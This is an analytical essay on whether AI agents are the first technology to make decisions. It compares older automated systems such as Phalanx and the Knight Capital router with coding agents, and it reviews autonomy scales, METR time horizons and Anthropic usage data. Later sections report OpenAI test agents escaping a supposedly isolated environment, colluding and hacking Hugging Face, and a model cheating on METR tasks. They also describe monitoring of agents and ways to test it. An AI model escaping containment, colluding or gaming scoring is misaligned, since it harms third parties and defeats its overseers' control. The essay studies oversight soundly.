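"Decide" is a strong word for Butz's regulator, in which an electric circuit closed when the room got cold, releasing a motor that opened the damper. It suits the T5 torpedo better, because the T5 could home in on the submarine that fired it. The T5 ran straight for a few hundred metres and then steered towards the loudest propeller noise it detected, so the German navy told submarine crews to dive and keep quiet after firing. Allied ships soon began towing noisemakers, and torpedoes steered towards those.

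Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for objects, works out from their speed and direction whether they threaten the ship, tracks them and fires. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, targeted the strips without anyone on board choosing them, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

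The Knight Capital router's error was the most expensive of the six. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server ran an old function that did not track whether customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, it made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 small orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight's systems had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

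### The older machines and a coding agent, scored

No published source scores these machines side by side, so the scores below are rough, unofficial estimates that apply two published schemes. The first four columns use the functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. "High" means that the machine does nearly all the work, and the selecting column gives a level from their ten-level list. The last two columns use the scales from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The coding agent is a product like Claude Code.

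| Machine | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out | Generality | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | High | About 10 | High | 1 | 1 |
| Homing torpedo | High | High | 10 | High | 1 | 1 |
| Autoland | High | High | 6 | High | 1 | 2 |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | High | High | 6 | High | 1 | 2 |
| Driverless metro | High | High | 7 | High | 1 | 2 |
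| Share-order router | High | High | 7 | High | 1 | 2 |
| Coding agent, 2026 | High | High | 5 by default, 7 with automatic approval | High | 3 | 4 |

The coding agent differs little from the other systems on the four functions. It scores lower for selecting than a torpedo from 1943, because nobody could call the torpedo back. Pilots can take over from autoland, and a Phalanx crew can order the gun to hold fire, so both systems are at level 6. The Lille trains and the router needed no approval but reported to people who were supposed to be watching. If "decides by itself" means choosing an action and carrying it out unsupervised, AI was not the first technology to do it, and Harari's sentence is false.

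The last two columns separate the coding agent from the older machines, but they don't record whether a machine learns or invents, and Harari requires both as well as the ability to decide. AlphaGo's published scores are 1 for generality and 2 for goal complexity, the same as the estimates for Phalanx. Yet AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing against itself, while engineers wrote the rules Phalanx follows. The table therefore counts against Harari's claim about decisions but has no bearing on his claim that AI is the first technology to create new ideas.

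### How the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon

American officials wrote about machines that select targets more than a decade before Harari's sentence. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It defines target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which is close to calling it a decision.

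The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition, keeps almost the same definition of an autonomous weapon but calls target selection an "identification". It also replaces a reference to munitions that can "independently select" targets with one to "automated target selection". The new wording makes the weapons sound less like decision-makers, although they can do the same things.

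The 2012 edition treated some target selection by machines as routine. New autonomous weapons generally needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Systems that defended a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks were exempt, as long as an operator could intervene and the system did not select people as targets. Phalanx fits this description, though the directive doesn't name it. The 2023 edition keeps the exemption, limits it to systems that target equipment, and extends it to the defence of crewless vehicles.

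Homing torpedoes are a harder case for the directive. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected the target, or the specific group of targets, that it engages. The department gives a particular flotilla of enemy ships as an example of such a group. A T5 fired at one convoy would therefore be semi-autonomous today, although the torpedo picked the ship. The same torpedo fired into a stretch of sea where enemy ships were likely to pass would probably be autonomous, because "enemy ships" in general are not a specific group. The classification depends on what the commander knew and chose, not on the torpedo's design. The directive also leaves out mines, which have long exploded under victims whom nobody picked individually.

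Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives two examples that show a weapon's independence depends little on recent AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, and it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Anduril's much newer Altius drones are more capable, since they can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but they had less permission to act. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

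A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

The official use of "select" does not show that these weapons are agents in any richer sense. Both editions require the people who authorise and operate a weapon to follow the law of war, whatever the weapon selects. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither edition requires a person to approve each shot, though officials and commentators often cite such a rule. The department evidently thought that a machine could choose a target while people remained answerable for the choice. Harari's argument about power concerns decisions that people can no longer correct, whereas a captain can switch Phalanx off.

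### Fixed rules and open-ended requests

People who still think AI is new can reasonably reply that the older machines applied a fixed rule to a narrow choice. Phalanx could shoot or hold fire, and engineers had decided in advance what would count as a threat. An AI agent receives a request in ordinary language and has to work out what the request requires.

Definitions of an agent differ on this point. Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition, one of those compared in *Characterizing AI Agents*, requires only autonomous action that meets a system's design objectives, and the Lille trains would meet it. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires a system to pursue goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The coding agent plausibly meets that condition, but Phalanx doesn't.

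A programmer might ask a coding agent to make all the tests of a program pass. The agent could repair the program or delete the failing tests. Either would satisfy the words of the request, so by doing one the agent decides what the request meant. The *Jarrett*'s gun also did something its crew hadn't intended, but it made no such choice. Its designers had already fixed what counted as a target, and their definition didn't exclude a cloud of metal strips.

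The agent works in several fields and the gun in one, but a higher score on generality doesn't fully describe the difference between them, because a system can have breadth without interpretation, or the reverse. A program that only books restaurant tables has a narrow job, yet it must interpret "somewhere quiet, but not too quiet". A mobile phone from 2005 could wake its owner, do sums and play games, but it did all of this by fixed rules, without interpreting anything.

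Interpretation fits better under goal complexity, where the published scale puts it on the top step, 5. That step also requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit. A coding agent usually interprets but doesn't generate goals, since its user supplies them. The table's estimate of 4 is therefore too low for interpretation, while a 5 would be too high for goal generation. Splitting the step in two would make the scale more useful here, because an agent that misreads its instructions needs different safeguards from one that invents its own goals.

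A thermostat doesn't interpret requests at all, because a setting of 20 degrees leaves nothing to work out. The ability to interpret is therefore a difference in kind between the thermostat and the coding agent by Adler's definition, though probably a superficial one, since developers produced that ability by training larger models on more text.

The boundary is awkward for Harari, however. Search engines were already guessing in the 1990s whether someone who typed "jaguar" meant the car or the animal, so language models were not the first software to do some interpreting. AlphaGo falls on the same side as the thermostat, because the rules of Go define winning completely. So does Harari's main example of AI agency, the social media feed. Its algorithms learned how to reach their goal but never had to interpret it, because time spent on a platform is easy to measure.

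Learning how to reach a goal is therefore a separate ability from working out what the goal is, and the older machines in the table had neither. A defensible version of Harari's claim would be that AI is the first technology to learn its own methods on a large scale, and that some recent AI also interprets what people ask of it. This claim is less striking than the original, but the thermostat is not a counterexample to it.

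### Bainbridge's ironies as a test of the record

If older machines also made decisions, people's experience of working with them should help with AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a good test of how far it helps, because its argument is short and its assumptions are easy to find. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process while an operator watched and took over if something went wrong.

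She argues that designers often automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over in an emergency, and she argues that this arrangement makes people worse at it. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching may have become a novice again, and knowledge fades too. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

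Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Asking operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argues that if designers can specify a decision fully, a computer will make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more precisely. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has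 "an impossible task".

The arguments about skill and attention concern people, so they should apply however the machine works. A programmer who reviews an agent's code for two years without writing any may lose some of the skill that reviewing requires. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, but how well the rule works depends on how good the reviewers are. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post for software practitioners, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them. It is still uncertain how much worse people become at taking over, because Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis and the study of expert nuclear operators disagree.

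The argument about checking applies less well to AI agents, because it starts from decisions that designers can fully specify, as they could for Phalanx and the Knight Capital router. Nobody can fully specify "make this program easier to use", so the agent has no written rules to break. In one way this helps the monitor, who only has to judge whether the result is acceptable. A programmer may be good at that, and she may also know better than the agent what she wanted.

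An AI agent is in some ways harder to supervise than a boiler. Bainbridge's remedies include alarms and displays that show target values, and they work because a boiler has a correct pressure. An open-ended request has no such value, so nobody can set an alarm to go off when the agent leaves the permitted range. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but wrong code can look as tidy as correct code.

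Bainbridge's argument also depends on time. She concluded that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure and much less effective when they are. Plant operators often had minutes to respond. If a process could fail within seconds, she advised a reliable automatic response or not building the plant at all. Someone whose coding agent makes a mess of a private copy of a program can usually stop it and spend the afternoon finding out why, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Her warnings apply most strongly to agents whose actions take effect at once, such as one that places orders with suppliers. Such an agent is more like the Knight Capital router than like a coding agent in a test environment.

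Even before AI agents existed, Bainbridge's paper on the ironies of automation had held up well. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for places where the ironies persisted. This makes it more likely that the problems aren't specific to one generation of machines, but it doesn't show that all of them carry over to a machine that interprets its instructions.

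Other lessons from the history of automation can be sorted the same way, by whether they depend on how people behave, on how quickly and irreversibly the machine acts, or on how narrow its abilities are. Lessons that depend on people are the safest to reuse. Lessons about speed apply if the AI system acts at a similar speed and people have similar chances to stop it. The *Jarrett* and Knight Capital accidents are useful for both kinds of lesson, since in each the machine did what its software specified, faster than people intervened.

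Lessons from the older machines are least reliable when they depend on those machines' narrowness. The gun could fire at the wrong object and the router could buy the wrong shares, but neither could send an email or delete a file. Anyone who understood those machines could list most of the damage they could do before switching them on. The list is much longer for an agent that can run commands on a computer, because it can do whatever its account permits. Its owner can shorten the list by giving the agent fewer tools and an account with fewer rights, which also makes experience with the older machines a better guide.

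## Where AI agents stand at the end of 2026

An owner can limit what an agent may do by giving it fewer tools and an account with fewer permissions. These limits don't show how much the agent could do alone or whether it will keep to them, so permissions, ability and compliance have to be assessed separately.

### What agents can do alone

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, published by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed on the short tasks and fail more often as the human time increases. METR fits a curve to these results to find the time horizon.

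The curve relies on a simple assumption:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

Here a is higher for more capable models, and b shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and a model has a 50% horizon of five hours. Halving the length of a task doubles the model's odds of success, so they are 4 to 1 (80%) at an hour and a quarter and 99 to 1 (99%) at about three minutes. Real values of b differ, but a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand over five-hour jobs without checking the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short.

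Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, 40 minutes for its o1 of December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 of August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and left too few failures to estimate the upper end precisely. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it said its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer.

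Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The scoring of cheating also affects the estimates. METR's June figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the result robust.

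Measuring autonomy in hours is only partly an improvement on a list of levels, because equal ratios of task length do not always correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming the straight line in the formula above. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly became harder for AI as they became longer, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easier range.

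In November METR updated its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

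Developers can train models on millions of programming attempts because a computer can check whether each program passes its tests, but no such check exists for a new research direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same gap inside the company, where Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but does much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic compares this to a career in which a junior employee fixes a button someone else reported as broken, a more experienced one works out why a network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next.

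Agents score lower in tests on real work than their time horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own capabilities index. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work show much shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published enough detail. METR doesn't dispute the general point. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and it found that agents do worse on messy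 tasks and when graders assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of Epoch's two leading models, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. It therefore got more than a third of them wrong at least once, which matters to anyone planning to run it unattended. Blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that this is the first model it has released to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on its own scale of dangerous abilities. Customers can still make the model ask permission for everything it does.

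### How much freedom users give

Companies can measure permission by counting what their customers do. Anthropic's February study used interactive sessions of Claude Code, about 500,000 for some analyses, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The sessions are complete but come from one product, while the tool calls come from thousands of customers but each shows only one action.

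The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when the program started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

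The rise continued smoothly through the release of new models. Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release if ability alone had driven the rise, so it concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this a "deployment overhang". As further evidence, it compares Claude's longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR's figure is human working time and Claude may finish a five-hour job in far less.

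Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these staff know the product unusually well, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Hong's results suggest that the users' caution may be justified on other kinds of work.

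The same study found that experienced users turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is probably right for some users, but the records don't measure how closely users were watching, and experienced users may interrupt more partly because they attempt harder tasks.

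Claude Code also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The study couldn't determine whether it stopped at the right moments. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

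The data on tool calls are broader but less precise. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. People closely directed some of the riskier work. Requests to move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks that a computer system was still running scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

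Anthropic lists several limits on these findings. The data cover only Anthropic's models, nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, and agents that take many small steps are over-represented. Claude classified the records, which privacy rules kept the researchers from reading. In checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper limits. Some of the apparent actions may have been simulations.

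Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over the seven months to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

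In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Claude took about twelve actions per prompt for users who knew the subject of the task well, and five for novices. The knowledgeable users' sessions also more often ended in a success that the researchers could confirm, for instance from passing tests.

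The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program or schedule starts the agent and nobody is there to answer. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most freedom there, so the 70% and 20% figures describe the more closely supervised part of Claude Code's activity.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September Anthropic published a figure for how much of its AI research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, plan the work, develop and test a solution, and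 put it into use, all without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the rating method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

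Claude therefore both collected and graded the evidence about its own role. The second copy guards against some errors, but both copies could tend to overrate AI's part or underrate human work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation in a corridor. The figure also depends on a grader's fine judgement of whether direction was "close". If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them up to AL4 in a few months. The index alone can't show whether the work itself changed as suddenly as the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests.

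In a later independent review of a slightly different question, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published a report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control of the research and use the models largely as assistants, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". This is consistent with an index that has nothing at AL5.

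METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up is evidence of usefulness but not of autonomy, since an assistant that never acted without permission could also double a team's speed. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and cut most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

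### Beyond permission

In July 2026, a group of AI agents went beyond the freedom people had given them. Campbell (2026) mentions in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that OpenAI disclosed its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their computer-security skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

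METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were not supposed to be in contact, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

None of the autonomy scales has a category for the agents' escape. Feng and colleagues grade how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user, and the agents in the test were already near the top of that scale by design. Escaping changed where they acted and on whose property, but not how much a user was involved. ExxonMobil's scheme caps an agent's permission at its capability, but a permission rating only records what a company decides to allow, and these agents went beyond what the company had allowed.

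The attack also weakens an exception that several writers had made. Feng and colleagues thought that full autonomy might be justified in a sealed environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accepted it where the agent's effects are wholly contained. OpenAI's staff presumably believed that they had met these conditions, but another company announced the damage before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anyone relying on the exception now needs evidence that the environment can contain agents as capable as the ones inside it.

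A hacked company is a rare and visible case, but Anthropic has published figures on smaller ones. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month, it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person.

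The blocking rate is hard to interpret because the monitor may stop harmless actions, and the rate doesn't include the harmful ones it missed. The definition of AL4 includes supervision by a person, but with 30,000 agents and 50 escalated cases a week, software does nearly all the checking of individual actions. The people who gave the agents their tasks may still judge the results.

### One coding agent at two settings

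Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The table below compares two settings, one where she approves every action and one where she has switched on automatic approval, with the user's role at each of Feng and colleagues' levels. The model, tools and request are the same in both.

| Level and user's role | She approves every action | Automatic approval |
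|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator, who plans and does the work with help on request | No, since the agent writes the page after one request | No, for the same reason |
| 2. Collaborator, who shares the work and can take it over | Yes. She sees each command first, and can refuse one and write the code herself | Partly. She can still edit the files, but the agent doesn't wait for her |
| 3. Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences | Partly. It asks her, but she also checks every step | Yes, if it stops to ask how the page should work |
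| 4. Approver, whom the agent contacts only about obstacles and important steps | No, because it contacts her about trivial steps as well | Only if it makes all the other choices itself |
| 5. Observer, who can only watch or switch it off | No | No, since she can send it a message at any time |

The first setting is level 2. The second is level 3 or 4, depending on what the agent does when it reaches a choice. Automatic approval lets the agent act without asking, but it may still ask. If it stops to ask whether the reset link should expire after an hour or a day, she is a consultant, even if she doesn't answer until after lunch.

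Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops give a rough idea of whether level 3 or level 4 is more common. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%, as a level 3 agent does. It stopped for passwords or access in 12% and for approval in 11%, which a level 4 agent would also do. Another 21% were requests for diagnostic information or test results, which could fit either level. The percentages only suggest that a typical session with automatic approval is closer to level 3, because they also include sessions without it and Claude classified the stops. The finding that people make most of the planning decisions also points to level 3.

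An agent running overnight on a schedule is working close to level 5 if nobody can answer its questions and it finishes or gives up on its own. This is true even if it has the same model and tools as an agent that someone is supervising. Much of this unsupervised use is missing from the published data.

The two settings also differ in what happens if the agent strays from its task. If it tries to change the site's payment records, which has nothing to do with passwords, the developer at level 2 sees the command and can refuse it, provided she reads commands before approving them. With automatic approval, only the limits on the agent's account or a monitor would stop it. No one has shown that either setting makes such an attempt more or less likely.

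### How the five positions can read the record

Harari's supporters can point out that Claude makes about 80% of the execution decisions in Claude Code, and that the agents in July chose a target nobody had given them. The second finding is better evidence for his view. It resembles his account of social media feeds, because in both cases the developers set a goal and the software found a way to pursue it that they hadn't wanted. But the choice of target doesn't show that the agents had a goal of their own. People still make most of the planning decisions, and no research at Anthropic has reached AL5, so "makes decisions by itself" is true of today's agents mainly in the sense that they decide how to carry out a task.

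METR's description of models as assistants supports those who call AI a tool. Margaryan could also cite the July attack, since talk of rogue agents distracts from the people who designed the test and its isolation. Holtgrave's version of the tool view has less support. He argued that a machine stops looking like an agent to someone who has learned what to expect from it, and the gains that knowledgeable users get from each prompt partly support this. But OpenAI's researchers were surprised even though they probably knew their agents as well as anyone could.

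Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is whether people can keep control by ordinary means such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Anthropic's monitor is one such measure. In July such measures either failed or were missing, and one incident can't show which. If similar escapes become rarer as companies apply known security practices, that would support their view. If escapes continue at companies that apply those practices well, that would count heavily against it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said of METR's November results that he wasn't surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks.

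The record fits graded scales of autonomy fairly well, since a user can move one product between levels by changing a setting. It fits profiles even better, because current agents are strong at checkable tasks, weaker at choosing goals and, on the evidence from July, not reliable at staying within limits. None of the profiles discussed so far has a dimension for staying within limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy comes closest, but it measures how much an agent can change its environment, whether or not anyone allowed it to.

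Timaite and Castelle would look at whom people held responsible. After the attack, the company had to explain itself, and nobody expected the agents to apologise or pay. By their test, this is a reason to doubt that the AI systems are agents in the social sense, even though news reports say they did the hacking.

### What would settle the placement

No experiment could place "AI agents" in general at one level, because a level applies to a particular agent with a particular setting and task. An inspector could find the level of a single installation by reading its permission settings and a few weeks of logs, and recording how many actions the agent took between human checks, why it stopped, and how often the user changed its plan. In the password example, this would distinguish level 3 from level 4 within a day or two.

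Measuring how much autonomy an agent could handle requires an experiment, such as Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, which adds help until the agent passes. The pass mark should depend on the job. METR's usual 50% is far too low for an agent that nobody checks, but might be fine for one whose drafts a person always reviews. The tasks should include messy ones like Epoch's. If agents failed such tasks alone but passed once a person told them which goal to pursue, their weakness would be in judgement, and level 3 would be about right. If they still failed with advice, they would need closer collaboration, whatever their time horizon.

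Outside raters could check Anthropic's 26% with less work by grading a random sample of the 378 detailed categories without seeing Claude's ratings. How often they agreed with Claude would show how much to trust the rest. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics, so such a check might happen. Publishing figures for non-interactive sessions would fill the largest gap in the usage data.

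Testing whether agents stay within their permissions is harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. One method is to plant opportunities to overstep in ordinary work, such as a file the agent can open but doesn't need, and record how often the agent takes them at each permission setting. Researchers could also test the monitors by adding known violations to the stream of actions and counting how many the monitors miss. That count would help show whether a blocking rate of one in 47,000 reflects few violations or many missed ones.
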